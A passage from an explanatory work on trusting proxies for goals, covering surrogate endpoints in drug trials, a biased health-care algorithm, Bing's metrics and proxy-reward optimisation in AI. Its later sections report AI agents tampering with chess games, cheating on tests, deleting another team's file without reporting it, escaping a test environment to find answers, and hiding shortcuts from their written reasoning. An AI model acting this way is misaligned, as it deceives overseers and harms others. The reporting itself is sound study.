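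Defenders of cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism can also point out that people seldom use these methods to maximise very hard. A transport ministry may compare four routes for a road, and a donor may move money between a few health charities. Deciding without a metric doesn't prevent omissions either, since business students in Bond, Carlson and Keeney's experiments failed to list many of their own objectives. This seems a good answer to the charge that the methods defeat themselves as people now practise them. It is weaker when a government applies one formula to thousands of projects over decades. Each road may do only a little harm to something the formula leaves out, and no single appraisal will show the total. To find out whether the formula is still doing good, somebody has to measure afterwards what happened to the things it was supposed to serve.

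## What have medical trials shown about trusting a stand-in for the outcome?

Medicine has the strongest evidence on this question, because a clinical trial can measure the figure and the goal in the same people. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the treatment by chance, so the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. If more of the treated patients then die, and the trial is large enough to make luck an unlikely explanation, researchers can attribute the extra deaths to the treatment.

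Trials that wait for deaths are slow and expensive, so many trials use a surrogate endpoint instead. This is a measurement, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that stands in for how patients feel, how well they function or how long they live. A drug can lower blood pressure within weeks, but showing that it prevents strokes may take thousands of patients and several years. Sometimes researchers have run the longer trial and found that a treatment that improved the surrogate increased deaths.

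### Three treatments that improved the surrogate

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Those with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, and several drugs could suppress the beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them saved lives. Its investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients, then randomly assigned the 1,727 whose extra beats were suppressed to a drug or a placebo. So in every patient whose survival they compared, the drugs had already improved the surrogate, the frequency of extra beats.

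*Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results after an average of ten months. Two of the trial's three drugs were encainide and flecainide, and 7.7 per cent of the 730 patients taking either of them had died, against 3.0 per cent of the 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial and could not explain the extra deaths. By the grades of validity set out earlier, suppressing extra beats was not valid even for improving, since these patients did better on placebo.

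The second trial, ILLUMINATE, tested torcetrapib, a drug that raises high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol. People with more HDL, often called good cholesterol, tend to have fewer heart attacks. The trial enrolled 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. All of them took a statin, a standard cholesterol-lowering drug, and half also took torcetrapib. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* reports that torcetrapib raised average HDL from 49 to 83 milligrams per decilitre. It also lowered low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol, the harmful kind, by about a quarter.

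The researchers ended the trial early, in December 2006. According to *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics*, torcetrapib increased the share of patients who died by 0.4 percentage points and the share who had heart attacks, strokes or similar events by 1.2 percentage points. It also raised systolic blood pressure (the upper reading) by 5.4 mmHg. The rise in blood pressure may account for some of the harm, but the researchers could not rule out that the drug's intended action was also harmful.

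The third trial, ACCORD, was about diabetes. Doctors track blood sugar with HbA1c, the percentage of a blood protein that has sugar attached, which reflects the average level over the past few months. Researchers assigned 10,251 patients to ordinary treatment or to intensive treatment that aimed for a normal HbA1c. Over about three and a half years, 257 patients died in the intensive group and 203 in the other, roughly 5 per cent against 4. The combined rate of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease was not lower in the intensive group by more than chance could explain.

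*Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* compares ACCORD with two similar trials:

| Trial | Patients | Final HbA1c, intensive v. standard | Severe low blood sugar | Deaths with intensive treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCORD | 10,251 | 6.4% v. 7.5% | 16.2% v. 5.1% | up 22% |
| ADVANCE | 11,140 | 6.4% v. 7.0% | 2.7% v. 1.0% | down 7% (may be chance) |
| VADT | 1,791 | 6.9% v. 8.4% | 21.1% v. 9.9% | up 6.5% (may be chance) |

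The intensive groups in ACCORD and ADVANCE reached the same HbA1c, but deaths clearly rose only in ACCORD's. The harm may therefore have come from how doctors lowered blood sugar or which patients they treated, rather than from a low HbA1c itself. Dangerously low blood sugar is an obvious possible cause, since it was much more common in ACCORD than in ADVANCE. But it was even more common in VADT, where deaths did not clearly rise, although that trial was small. ACCORD is also the least certain of the three cases, because chance would produce a gap in deaths at least this large about one time in 25 if intensive treatment made no difference.

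### A surrogate with a better record

LDL cholesterol has been a much more reliable stand-in. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) gives it as its example of a validated surrogate, meaning that a body of evidence shows it reliably predicts a treatment's effect on patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs in the United States, accepts a fall in LDL as evidence that a drug reduces the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

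LDL cholesterol is a validated surrogate for cardiovascular disease, but a new drug can lower it without helping patients. Statins lower LDL and prevent heart attacks, though on its own this benefit could come from something else that statins do. The case for LDL became stronger when other drugs that lower it in different ways also did well in trials, including the OSLER, ODYSSEY and IMPROVE-IT studies that *Evidence-based goals in LDL-C reduction* discusses. However, the same review describes two trials in which adding niacin, a form of vitamin B3 that also lowers LDL, to statins did not reduce cardiovascular disease or deaths. Another drug, torcetrapib, lowered LDL by a quarter, but patients who took it died at a higher rate.

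### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989 a formal definition of a good surrogate. Statisticians usually break it down into four criteria:

1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the outcome.
3. The surrogate is associated with the outcome.
4. Among patients with the same surrogate value, the outcome does not depend on which treatment they received.

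If W is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome, the fourth criterion is

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

Once we know the surrogate S, also knowing the treatment W doesn't help us predict the outcome Y. The surrogate therefore has to capture the treatment's whole effect on Y, including any effect through side effects.

A correlation within patients satisfies only the third criterion. Doctors knew that people with many extra heartbeats died sooner and that people with high HDL had fewer heart attacks. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* quotes the statistician Thomas Fleming's warning that "correlation does not make a surrogate". It adds the example of fluoride, which increased bone density in people with osteoporosis but also increased the number of fractures.

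The fourth criterion is hard to check. To test it for a new drug, researchers need to know how patients on that drug fared, and once they know that, they no longer need the surrogate. A small trial can also miss a real remaining effect, so a surrogate may pass the test because the data are poor.

### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve the surrogate and still do harm, even though patients with better surrogate values do better whether or not they take it. Here is an invented trial with 1,000 patients in each group, in which the surrogate is a steady heartbeat:

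| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a steady heartbeat | 500 | 900 |
| Deaths among them | 20 (4%) | 90 (10%) |
| Patients with an irregular heartbeat | 500 | 100 |
| Deaths among them | 60 (12%) | 18 (18%) |
| All deaths | 80 | 108 |

In both groups, patients with a steady heartbeat have a death rate 8 percentage points lower. The drug gives 400 more patients a steady heartbeat, which should prevent 400 × 8% = 32 deaths. But the drug is also slightly poisonous, adding 6 points to every treated patient's risk and causing 60 deaths, for a net increase of 28. An analyst who had only the heartbeat readings and the untreated patients' death rates would have predicted 48 deaths among the treated, fewer than half the true number.

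The poison breaks Prentice's fourth criterion, because treated patients die more often than untreated patients with the same heartbeat. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) points out that a hidden common cause can also break it, even if the drug has no side effects.

Suppose that half of 1,000 patients are robust and half are frail, and that a blood marker is high in 80 per cent of the robust but only 20 per cent of the frail. A high marker raises the risk of death from 2 to 4 per cent in robust patients and from 20 to 22 per cent in frail ones. Of the 500 patients with a high marker, 38 die, compared with 82 of the 500 with a low marker, because most patients with a low marker are frail. A drug that raised the marker in everybody would increase total deaths from 120 to 130, even though a high marker looks protective.

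### Comparing whole trials

A direct harm is specific to a drug, so to find one, researchers have to study several treatments rather than more untreated patients. To validate a surrogate across trials, statisticians collect randomised trials that measured both endpoints and calculate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and on the outcome in each one. They then fit a line that predicts the second effect from the first. The line's R-squared is the share of the variation in outcome effects between trials that the surrogate effects account for. If it is 1, the surrogate effect predicts the outcome effect exactly, and if it is 0, the line predicts no better than the average outcome effect across the trials.

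For example, suppose that five drugs lower a marker by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent and prevent 3, 4, 11, 10 and 17 deaths per thousand patients. With the trials weighted equally, the best line is

deaths prevented = 0.34 × (percentage fall in the marker) − 1.2

and R-squared is 0.89. The line predicts no benefit from a drug that lowers the marker by less than about 3.5 per cent, so a small improvement in a good surrogate may be worth nothing. R-squared does not measure how steep the line is. It could be close to 1 for a marker that has to change enormously to save one life.

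Five trials are also too few to show that the surrogate is highly reliable. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* describes the standard used by the German institute that assesses new medicines. The institute calls a surrogate highly reliable only if the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation R is at least 0.85 (an R-squared of 0.72). In the example, R is 0.94, but with five trials the lower end is only about 0.36. Meeting the standard with the same correlation would take about 18 trials.

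According to the same source, researchers should validate a surrogate separately for each class of drug. If every trial on the plot tested a statin, the line is a good guide to another statin. A drug that works differently, as torcetrapib did, is like a plan outside the record, and the line may not apply to it.

### Combining several short-term measures

If one surrogate misses part of a treatment's effect, others may capture it. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that judges advertisements by clicks. Clicks predict sales as long as the advertisements are informative, but a clickbait advertisement attracts clicks from people who don't want the product. Also counting the time visitors spend on the website would reduce the error. An index that included blood pressure as well as cholesterol would have counted at least one of torcetrapib's harmful effects.

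Their surrogate index weights each short-term measure by how well it helps to predict the long-term outcome. It takes three steps:

1. Find a group of people whose short-term and long-term results are both known, and fit a formula that predicts the second from the first.
2. Apply the formula to the short-term results of everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average in the treated group.

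Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian programme of the late 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside County, a randomised trial assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set the later Riverside records aside and tried to estimate this effect from the early ones, using a formula fitted to data on employment, earnings and welfare payments for 13,725 people in three other parts of California.

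| Quarters of data | Estimate if the early effect simply continues | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index was close to the true figure, while the simple estimate was almost twice as high because the programme's effect faded. The nine-year average includes those six quarters, which makes the test slightly easier. For the other 30 quarters alone, the index still did well, predicting an effect of about 5.0 points when the real one was about 5.3.

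The method rests on three assumptions. The first is that nothing hidden influences who gets the treatment, which randomisation ensures. The second is that the short-term measures together meet Prentice's fourth criterion. The third, called comparability, is that short-term results predict long-term ones in the same way in both groups of people. In normal use, nobody can test the last two because the experiment's long-term results are missing.

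With the full GAIN records, the researchers could test these assumptions. Six quarters of data passed the test of Prentice's criterion, but comparability failed. People in Riverside worked slightly less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early record. The index's estimate of the programme's effect probably stayed accurate because a gap that is the same for treated and untreated people disappears when one group's average is subtracted from the other's.

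The result also depends mostly on the assumptions. Without assuming Prentice's criterion, six quarters of data are consistent with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. Athey and colleagues therefore propose applying validation across trials to the whole index, by building up a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several experiments.

### How many approved drugs rest on surrogates

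The FDA can grant full approval based on a surrogate known to predict benefit to patients. For serious conditions with few treatments, it can also grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, but the company must then run a further trial to confirm the benefit. By June 2025 there had been 333 accelerated approvals based on surrogates, according to FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025).

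Full approvals also rely on surrogates. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* cites recent reviews that found over half of all drug approvals in the United States and the European Union were based on them. For cancer, Brian Shkabari and colleagues examined 385 American approvals from 2006 to 2025. The share based mainly on survival fell from 40 per cent in the first five years to 18.7 per cent in the last five. The share based on response rate, the proportion of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount, rose from 10 to 42.6 per cent (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*). The most common surrogate used to be progression-free survival, the time before the cancer grows or the patient dies, and Shkabari's team notes that response rate is more weakly correlated with survival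 than this earlier measure was.

Few of these surrogates have been tested by that comparison across trials. Joshua Wallach and colleagues looked for such evidence on 37 surrogates that the FDA lists for chronic diseases other than cancer (Jordan, 2024). According to MDedge, they found no meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of trials) for 59 per cent of them, and few of the rest had strong evidence. For cancer, only one of 15 analyses by the FDA found a strong correlation between a surrogate and overall survival.

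The evidence is similarly limited in England, where the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which drugs to pay for. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* found 37 surrogates in 18 of NICE's cancer appraisals, and only six came with a measured association with the final outcome. A surrogate may still predict the final outcome well even if no meta-analysis has shown that it does.

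### The cost of waiting

Regulators reply that patients die while researchers collect better evidence. The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992 in response to the AIDS crisis, and early HIV drugs reached patients because they raised the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. Kaltenboeck and colleagues also credit the pathway with early access to imatinib, a highly effective leukaemia drug. They cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each. In a 25-year review defending the pathway, FDA staff found that a benefit had since been confirmed for more than half of the cancer drugs, according to Citeline's *Accelerated Approval*.

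Faster trials may also encourage companies to develop more drugs. IFP, an American think tank, cites an estimate that bringing a drug to market a year sooner raises research investment by 7 to 23 per cent.

The average gain hides large differences between drugs. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 179,000 people on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, gained 76,164 years of life in total from cancer drugs under accelerated approval. Three approvals accounted for 68 per cent of that gain. Only 45 per cent of the patients received a drug that extends survival, and 17 per cent received one for a use that later lost its approval.

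The argument for relying on a surrogate instead of waiting for the outcome is strongest when the alternative is very bad. A patient with a fatal cancer and no other treatment has little to lose if the surrogate turns out to be wrong. The patients in CAST had few or no symptoms, and 97 per cent of those on placebo were still alive after ten months, so a misleading surrogate could do them great harm.

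Urgency can justify giving patients a drug before anyone has measured its effect on survival, but it is a poor reason never to measure it. Naci and colleagues report that in more than half of accelerated approvals, the confirmatory trial also used a surrogate, so a drug that passed may still not have been shown to help anyone live longer or feel better. After full approval, the FDA can no longer ask for an outcome trial, and a researcher quoted by RAPS says companies have little incentive to run one that might go badly. Since 2022, American law has allowed the FDA to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. This should reduce delays, but the trial will show whether patients live longer only if it measures survival.

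## What has happened when software was given the wrong objective?

A wrong objective is easier to study in software, because researchers can often record both the score a program was maximising and how well the same run achieved what they wanted, much as CAST could count extra heartbeats and deaths in the same patients. Two well-documented cases come from systems in everyday use, whose owners had chosen figures of merit that looked reasonable.

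### Illness measured by its cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs. They can't offer it to everyone, so they use an algorithm to pick the patients likely to need it most. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of one widely used algorithm, which predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Caring for sicker people usually costs more, so cost looked like a fair stand-in for need.

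But *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* explains that Black patients typically have lower costs because they are less likely to seek or receive care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. At the score that automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients, an average of 4.8 against 3.8. The cost forecasts were about right for both groups, so comparing them with later bills would not have revealed the problem.

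According to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, an ideal score with no disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Obermeyer's team worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84 per cent. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes the corrected algorithm as both fairer and more accurate, but adds that the original findings came from a single algorithm at one academic medical centre.

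Cost was probably still valid for improving on a random choice of patients, because expensive patients are sicker on average. But it was not valid for ranking patients, and a programme with limited places needs to rank those near the cut-off correctly. Nobody had searched hard for high scores or tried to cheat. The algorithm's ranking of who needed help reproduced an existing inequality in who gets treated.

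### A search engine that earned more by working worse

Online companies test a change by showing it to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. They call the figure of merit for such a test the overall evaluation criterion. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a fault gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10 per cent and revenue per user by over 30 per cent.

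When a fault made Bing's search results worse, users had to search again to find what they wanted. They also clicked on more advertisements, which were now more useful relative to the search results. Bing's executives had set its share of all web searches and its revenue per search as top long-term goals. The short-term versions of those goals improved greatly because of the fault, so optimising them would have meant deliberately making the results worse.

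To find a better criterion, the researchers split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users isn't a useful measure in an experiment, because the design fixes how many are in each group. Sessions per user should rise, since satisfied users come back. Queries per session should usually fall, because people who find the answer quickly don't need to search again, although the number also falls when people give up.

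Suppose, with invented numbers, that a typical user has ten sessions a month and makes two queries in each, for a total of 20. The fault raises the number of queries per session to 2.4, so the monthly total rises to 24. If the user later tires of poor results and has only seven sessions a month, the total falls to 16.8. A short experiment would measure only the initial rise.

Bing made sessions per user a key part of its criterion. This is still a proxy, since someone who gives up and tries again later also adds a session. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count completed tasks, but they had no good way to identify them. The criterion still allowed some changes that raised revenue. In *introduction and motivation*, a chapter of a later textbook, Kohavi, Tang and Xu write that Bing weighs revenue against several measures of users' experience, and they describe a change that raised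 revenue dramatically without significantly harming those measures.

### More capable programs found worse plans

In the health and search cases, researchers discovered the mistake after people had chosen the figure. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, chose faulty figures deliberately. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. They trained programs on nine faulty rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and a video game, and also scored the programs on the intended reward.

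They then made the programs more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks 100- to 10,000-fold. In most of the pairs where the true reward fell, it fell suddenly at a certain network size, when the program switched to a different kind of plan.

| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, abruptly |
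| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the junction | Yes, abruptly |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes, abruptly |
| Video game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Video game | Penalty for shooting added | No |
| Blood sugar | Health risk instead of cost to the patient | Yes, gradually |

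In the third of these tests, the program controlled a car joining a motorway from a slip road. Smaller networks merged the car, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks kept it stopped on the slip road, which scores well because it keeps the average speed high. Suppose that 20 cars are travelling at 60 miles an hour and would all slow to 50 if the car merged. If it merges, the average speed of all 21 cars is 50. If it stays stopped, the average is about 57, but its passengers never get to work, much as Hitch's convoy never leaves harbour.

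A human traffic engineer would not propose this plan, so average speed might be an adequate measure for comparing three junction designs that engineers drew up.

The past correlation between the proxy and the true reward would have given little warning. In most of the pairs, it was strong and positive both early in training and at the end, although lower at the end. Average speed was the only proxy with a negative correlation. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful programs by comparing their actions with those of a smaller program that people had checked. They measured how often each detector rated a harmful program as more suspicious than an acceptable one, where guessing would be right half the time. Every detector they tried was right less than 60 per cent of the time on at least one of the five tasks.

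Four of the nine faulty proxies did no harm as the networks grew. In the video game, the proxy rewarded a plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks shot less, but they flew better and survived longer, which served the proxy and also earned game points for passing checkpoints.

The count of five failures depends partly on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the blood-sugar simulation, larger networks made dangerous lows less likely but used more insulin. The researchers counted this as a failure because the true reward was the expected cost to a patient of limited means, and the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. Many patients would prefer the safer treatment anyway. In the epidemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use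 and the average level of restrictions low. They did worse on the true reward because it included the political damage from acting before people could see the danger. As the theorems on incomplete objectives predict, a feature left out of the objective got worse, but some voters might have thought the earlier restrictions were the better policy.

### Measuring the rise and fall of true reward

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, because asking people about every answer would take too long. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its output, optimised answers to score well on the proxies, and then scored the results with the gold model.

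They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n, the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot itself. They measured optimisation pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which describes how far the range of answers has moved from what the chatbot originally produced. The gold score R followed these curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
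- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α is how quickly the true score improves at first, and β is how quickly the proxy's errors eat into the improvement. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the formula gives these results:

| Answers compared | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
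| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

Choosing among 10,000 answers gives a slightly worse result than choosing among ten, even though the proxy's score keeps rising. In the clinic example, by contrast, a longer list of sites always led to a better clinic on average, because the errors were independent of true value and had light tails.

The problem was no worse in larger chatbots. They gained less from optimisation because they started out better, but the gap between the proxy and gold scores was very similar, and the gold score peaked at about the same distance from the starting point. This seems to conflict with the results of Pan and colleagues, whose larger networks did worse. The results may differ because Gao and colleagues compared chatbots that had moved equally far from their starting points, while a larger network in a traffic simulation can reach plans that a smaller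 one never finds.

The researchers also tried penalising the chatbot for moving away from its original answers. At any given distance from those answers, the gold score was no better than without the penalty, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Because the gold model was also software, the experiment measured how far a small copy drifts from a large original and did not test whether people would have liked the answers.

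### Later curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a chatbot directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods too. The paper measured true quality by how often another language model, GPT-4, preferred the chatbots' answers. The chatbots tended to exploit answer length, but correcting for length did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

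More data about people's preferences makes a proxy more accurate. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data to the scaling law and tested it with a much larger gold model. Their formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. This is useful to a developer who has a gold model, but most planners have nothing equivalent from which to estimate the formula's constants.

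Detailed marking schemes have the same problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on rewards from a rubric, a written list of criteria for marking answers. On difficult health questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent after about 240 training steps. By step 600 it had slipped to about 28 per cent, while the proxy score had reached 72 per cent. On science questions, the gold score fell by 22 points.

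The curve doesn't always rise at first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal model whose accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 per cent at step 15 of training to 44 per cent at step 30 and 33 per cent at step 45, while its proxy reward improved. In a separate comparison on 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only four of its earlier mistakes. Its answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

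A faulty proxy can also be harmless however strongly it is optimised. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is always exactly ten points too high still ranks every answer correctly. The paper cites work by Khalaf and colleagues, which found that true performance can follow several patterns as optimisation increases, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. The paper also describes a case where optimisation changed only a program's written instructions. One change raised agreement with the expected explanations from 23.1 to 80 per cent by copying their vocabulary, but the program became no more precise at identifying defects.

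### Cheating on tests in 2025 and 2026

AI agents that write code, run commands and edit files can sometimes raise their score by interfering with the test, which researchers call reward hacking. In 2025 Palisade Research asked models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 never won fairly but tampered with the game in 88 per cent of its runs. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to tamper in 36 per cent of its 123 runs. The models had no honest way to win, so these rates are weak evidence of how often they cheated at tasks they could do.

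Newer tests use more ordinary tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines its figures with some from a Ukrainian news report on the same test, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
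|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The task did not mention the other team's needs, but a human employee would probably have considered them without being told.

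Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to get worse as models grew unless somebody took countermeasures. Some of the most capable models in the table cheat the least, which suggests that countermeasures can work. The table can't show which measures made the difference, because the models differ in many other ways. A low cheating rate on 25 scenarios also doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

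Checking an agent's work afterwards is difficult too. Meta built a set of 169 long research runs that contained cheating, most of which the researchers had inserted. The typical run included one dishonest command among hundreds of honest ones. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) reports that the best model at finding these commands scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheating and false alarms.

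It is often unclear whether an agent means to deceive anyone, just as it is with managers who chase a survey score. *why do models task game* found that models that cheat more when acting as agents also tend to invent plausible answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a software tool that does not exist. Before misreporting their work, the models often wrote nothing more suspicious than "Let me summarize what I've done." They may have a general habit of producing whatever looks like a good answer, but the two problems could also occur together because some developers care less about both.

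Cheating agents are therefore a better guide to how employees and contractors might respond to a target than to how a planner chooses among plans. The percentages don't apply to employees and contractors, though, because people have reputations to protect and usually know what their employer would object to.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out how a model reached its result. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google's penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

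Anyone who tracked only the shortcuts the model discussed would have thought the training had made it more honest. The penalty also meant that developers could no longer count shortcuts from the model's reasoning if it had learned not to mention them. Google gives the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Written reasoning can be incomplete even without such a penalty. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes models trained on tasks with deliberate loopholes. The models learned to use the loopholes more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most tests they mentioned doing so in their reasoning in less than 2 per cent of cases.

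Human organisations can make the same mistake when they penalise people for reporting problems. If a delivery firm fines drivers for each damaged parcel they record, it should expect fewer records whether or not the drivers take more care. The Google case illustrates how this happens, but the firm can't use it to estimate the size of the effect, because drivers may also take more care to avoid the fine.

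### Changing the objective or the instructions

The corrections to the health algorithm and to Bing's criterion dealt with the source of the error. In each case, somebody had worked out what the figure of merit left out and could measure it or something close to it. Correcting for length in chatbots was less successful, perhaps because length was only one of many ways to score well on the proxy.

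Developers can also keep updating the objective. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that repeatedly retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, though each round helps less than the one before. New feedback covers the kinds of answer that the last round of optimisation produced, which the earlier data could not have included. *Rubric Dropout* proposes the cheaper method of dropping part of the marking scheme during training, so that the model has no fixed list to exploit.

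Giving a clearer instruction takes even less work. Telling an agent to free up space without deleting anything in use at least supplies the missing part of the objective. But a warning may stop only the shortcut it describes, just as each of Hitch's added constraints ruled out only one absurd convoy. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) is designed to test this by hiding known loopholes in coding tasks and varying how much the instructions reveal about them.

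## Does making a plan robust protect it against a wrong objective?

A plan that does acceptably in many possible futures protects against bad forecasts. It gives much less protection against a bad figure of merit, because the planner uses that same figure to decide what is acceptable. Making a plan robust is therefore of limited help to a planner who cannot list everything the figure leaves out.

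### Worst-case and regret rules

The simplest robust rule is the worst-case rule, or maximin, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. The planner scores every plan in every future and picks the plan whose lowest score is highest. Under minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, the planner picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. A plan's regret in a given future is the gap between its score and the best score any plan achieves there.

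Suppose a river authority scores three flood-defence plans by how much damage they would prevent in each of two possible climates. Plan C keeps the present defences. The score leaves out the harm that building new defences would do to fisheries, and that harm is the same in both climates.

| Plan | Scores in the two climates | Largest regret | Omitted harm | True values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 and 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 and 2 |
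| B | 10 and 4 | 3 | 1 | 9 and 3 |
| C | 6 and 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 and 6 |

A's lowest score is 7, against 4 for B and 6 for C, so the worst-case rule picks A. A also has the smallest regret and the highest average. But by true value, A is the worst of the three plans in both climates, and the authority would do better to build nothing. Applied to the true values, the worst-case rule would have picked C.

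Testing the plans in more climates may not reveal the mistake. The true value is the score minus the harm, and each new climate gives the authority three more scores that leave out the harm. Testing a thousand climates might only make A look safer. Extra futures expose an omission when the harm affects the figure of merit itself, as when the figure is profit and poor service drives customers away.

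Wald acknowledged this limit. Ben-Haim's *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* quotes him as writing that the choice of loss function, which sets how bad each mistake would be, "is not a statistical question and is considered here as given".

### Robust Decision Making

Far more of the effort in Robust Decision Making, the method RAND used on the Californian water agency's plan, goes into the futures. Lempert and colleagues describe the method as a cycle. The decision-makers first define their goals, their options and what they are unsure of. Analysts then do the computer runs and look for what the plan's failures have in common. Finally, the decision-makers consider changes that would prevent those failures, and may start again with a revised plan.

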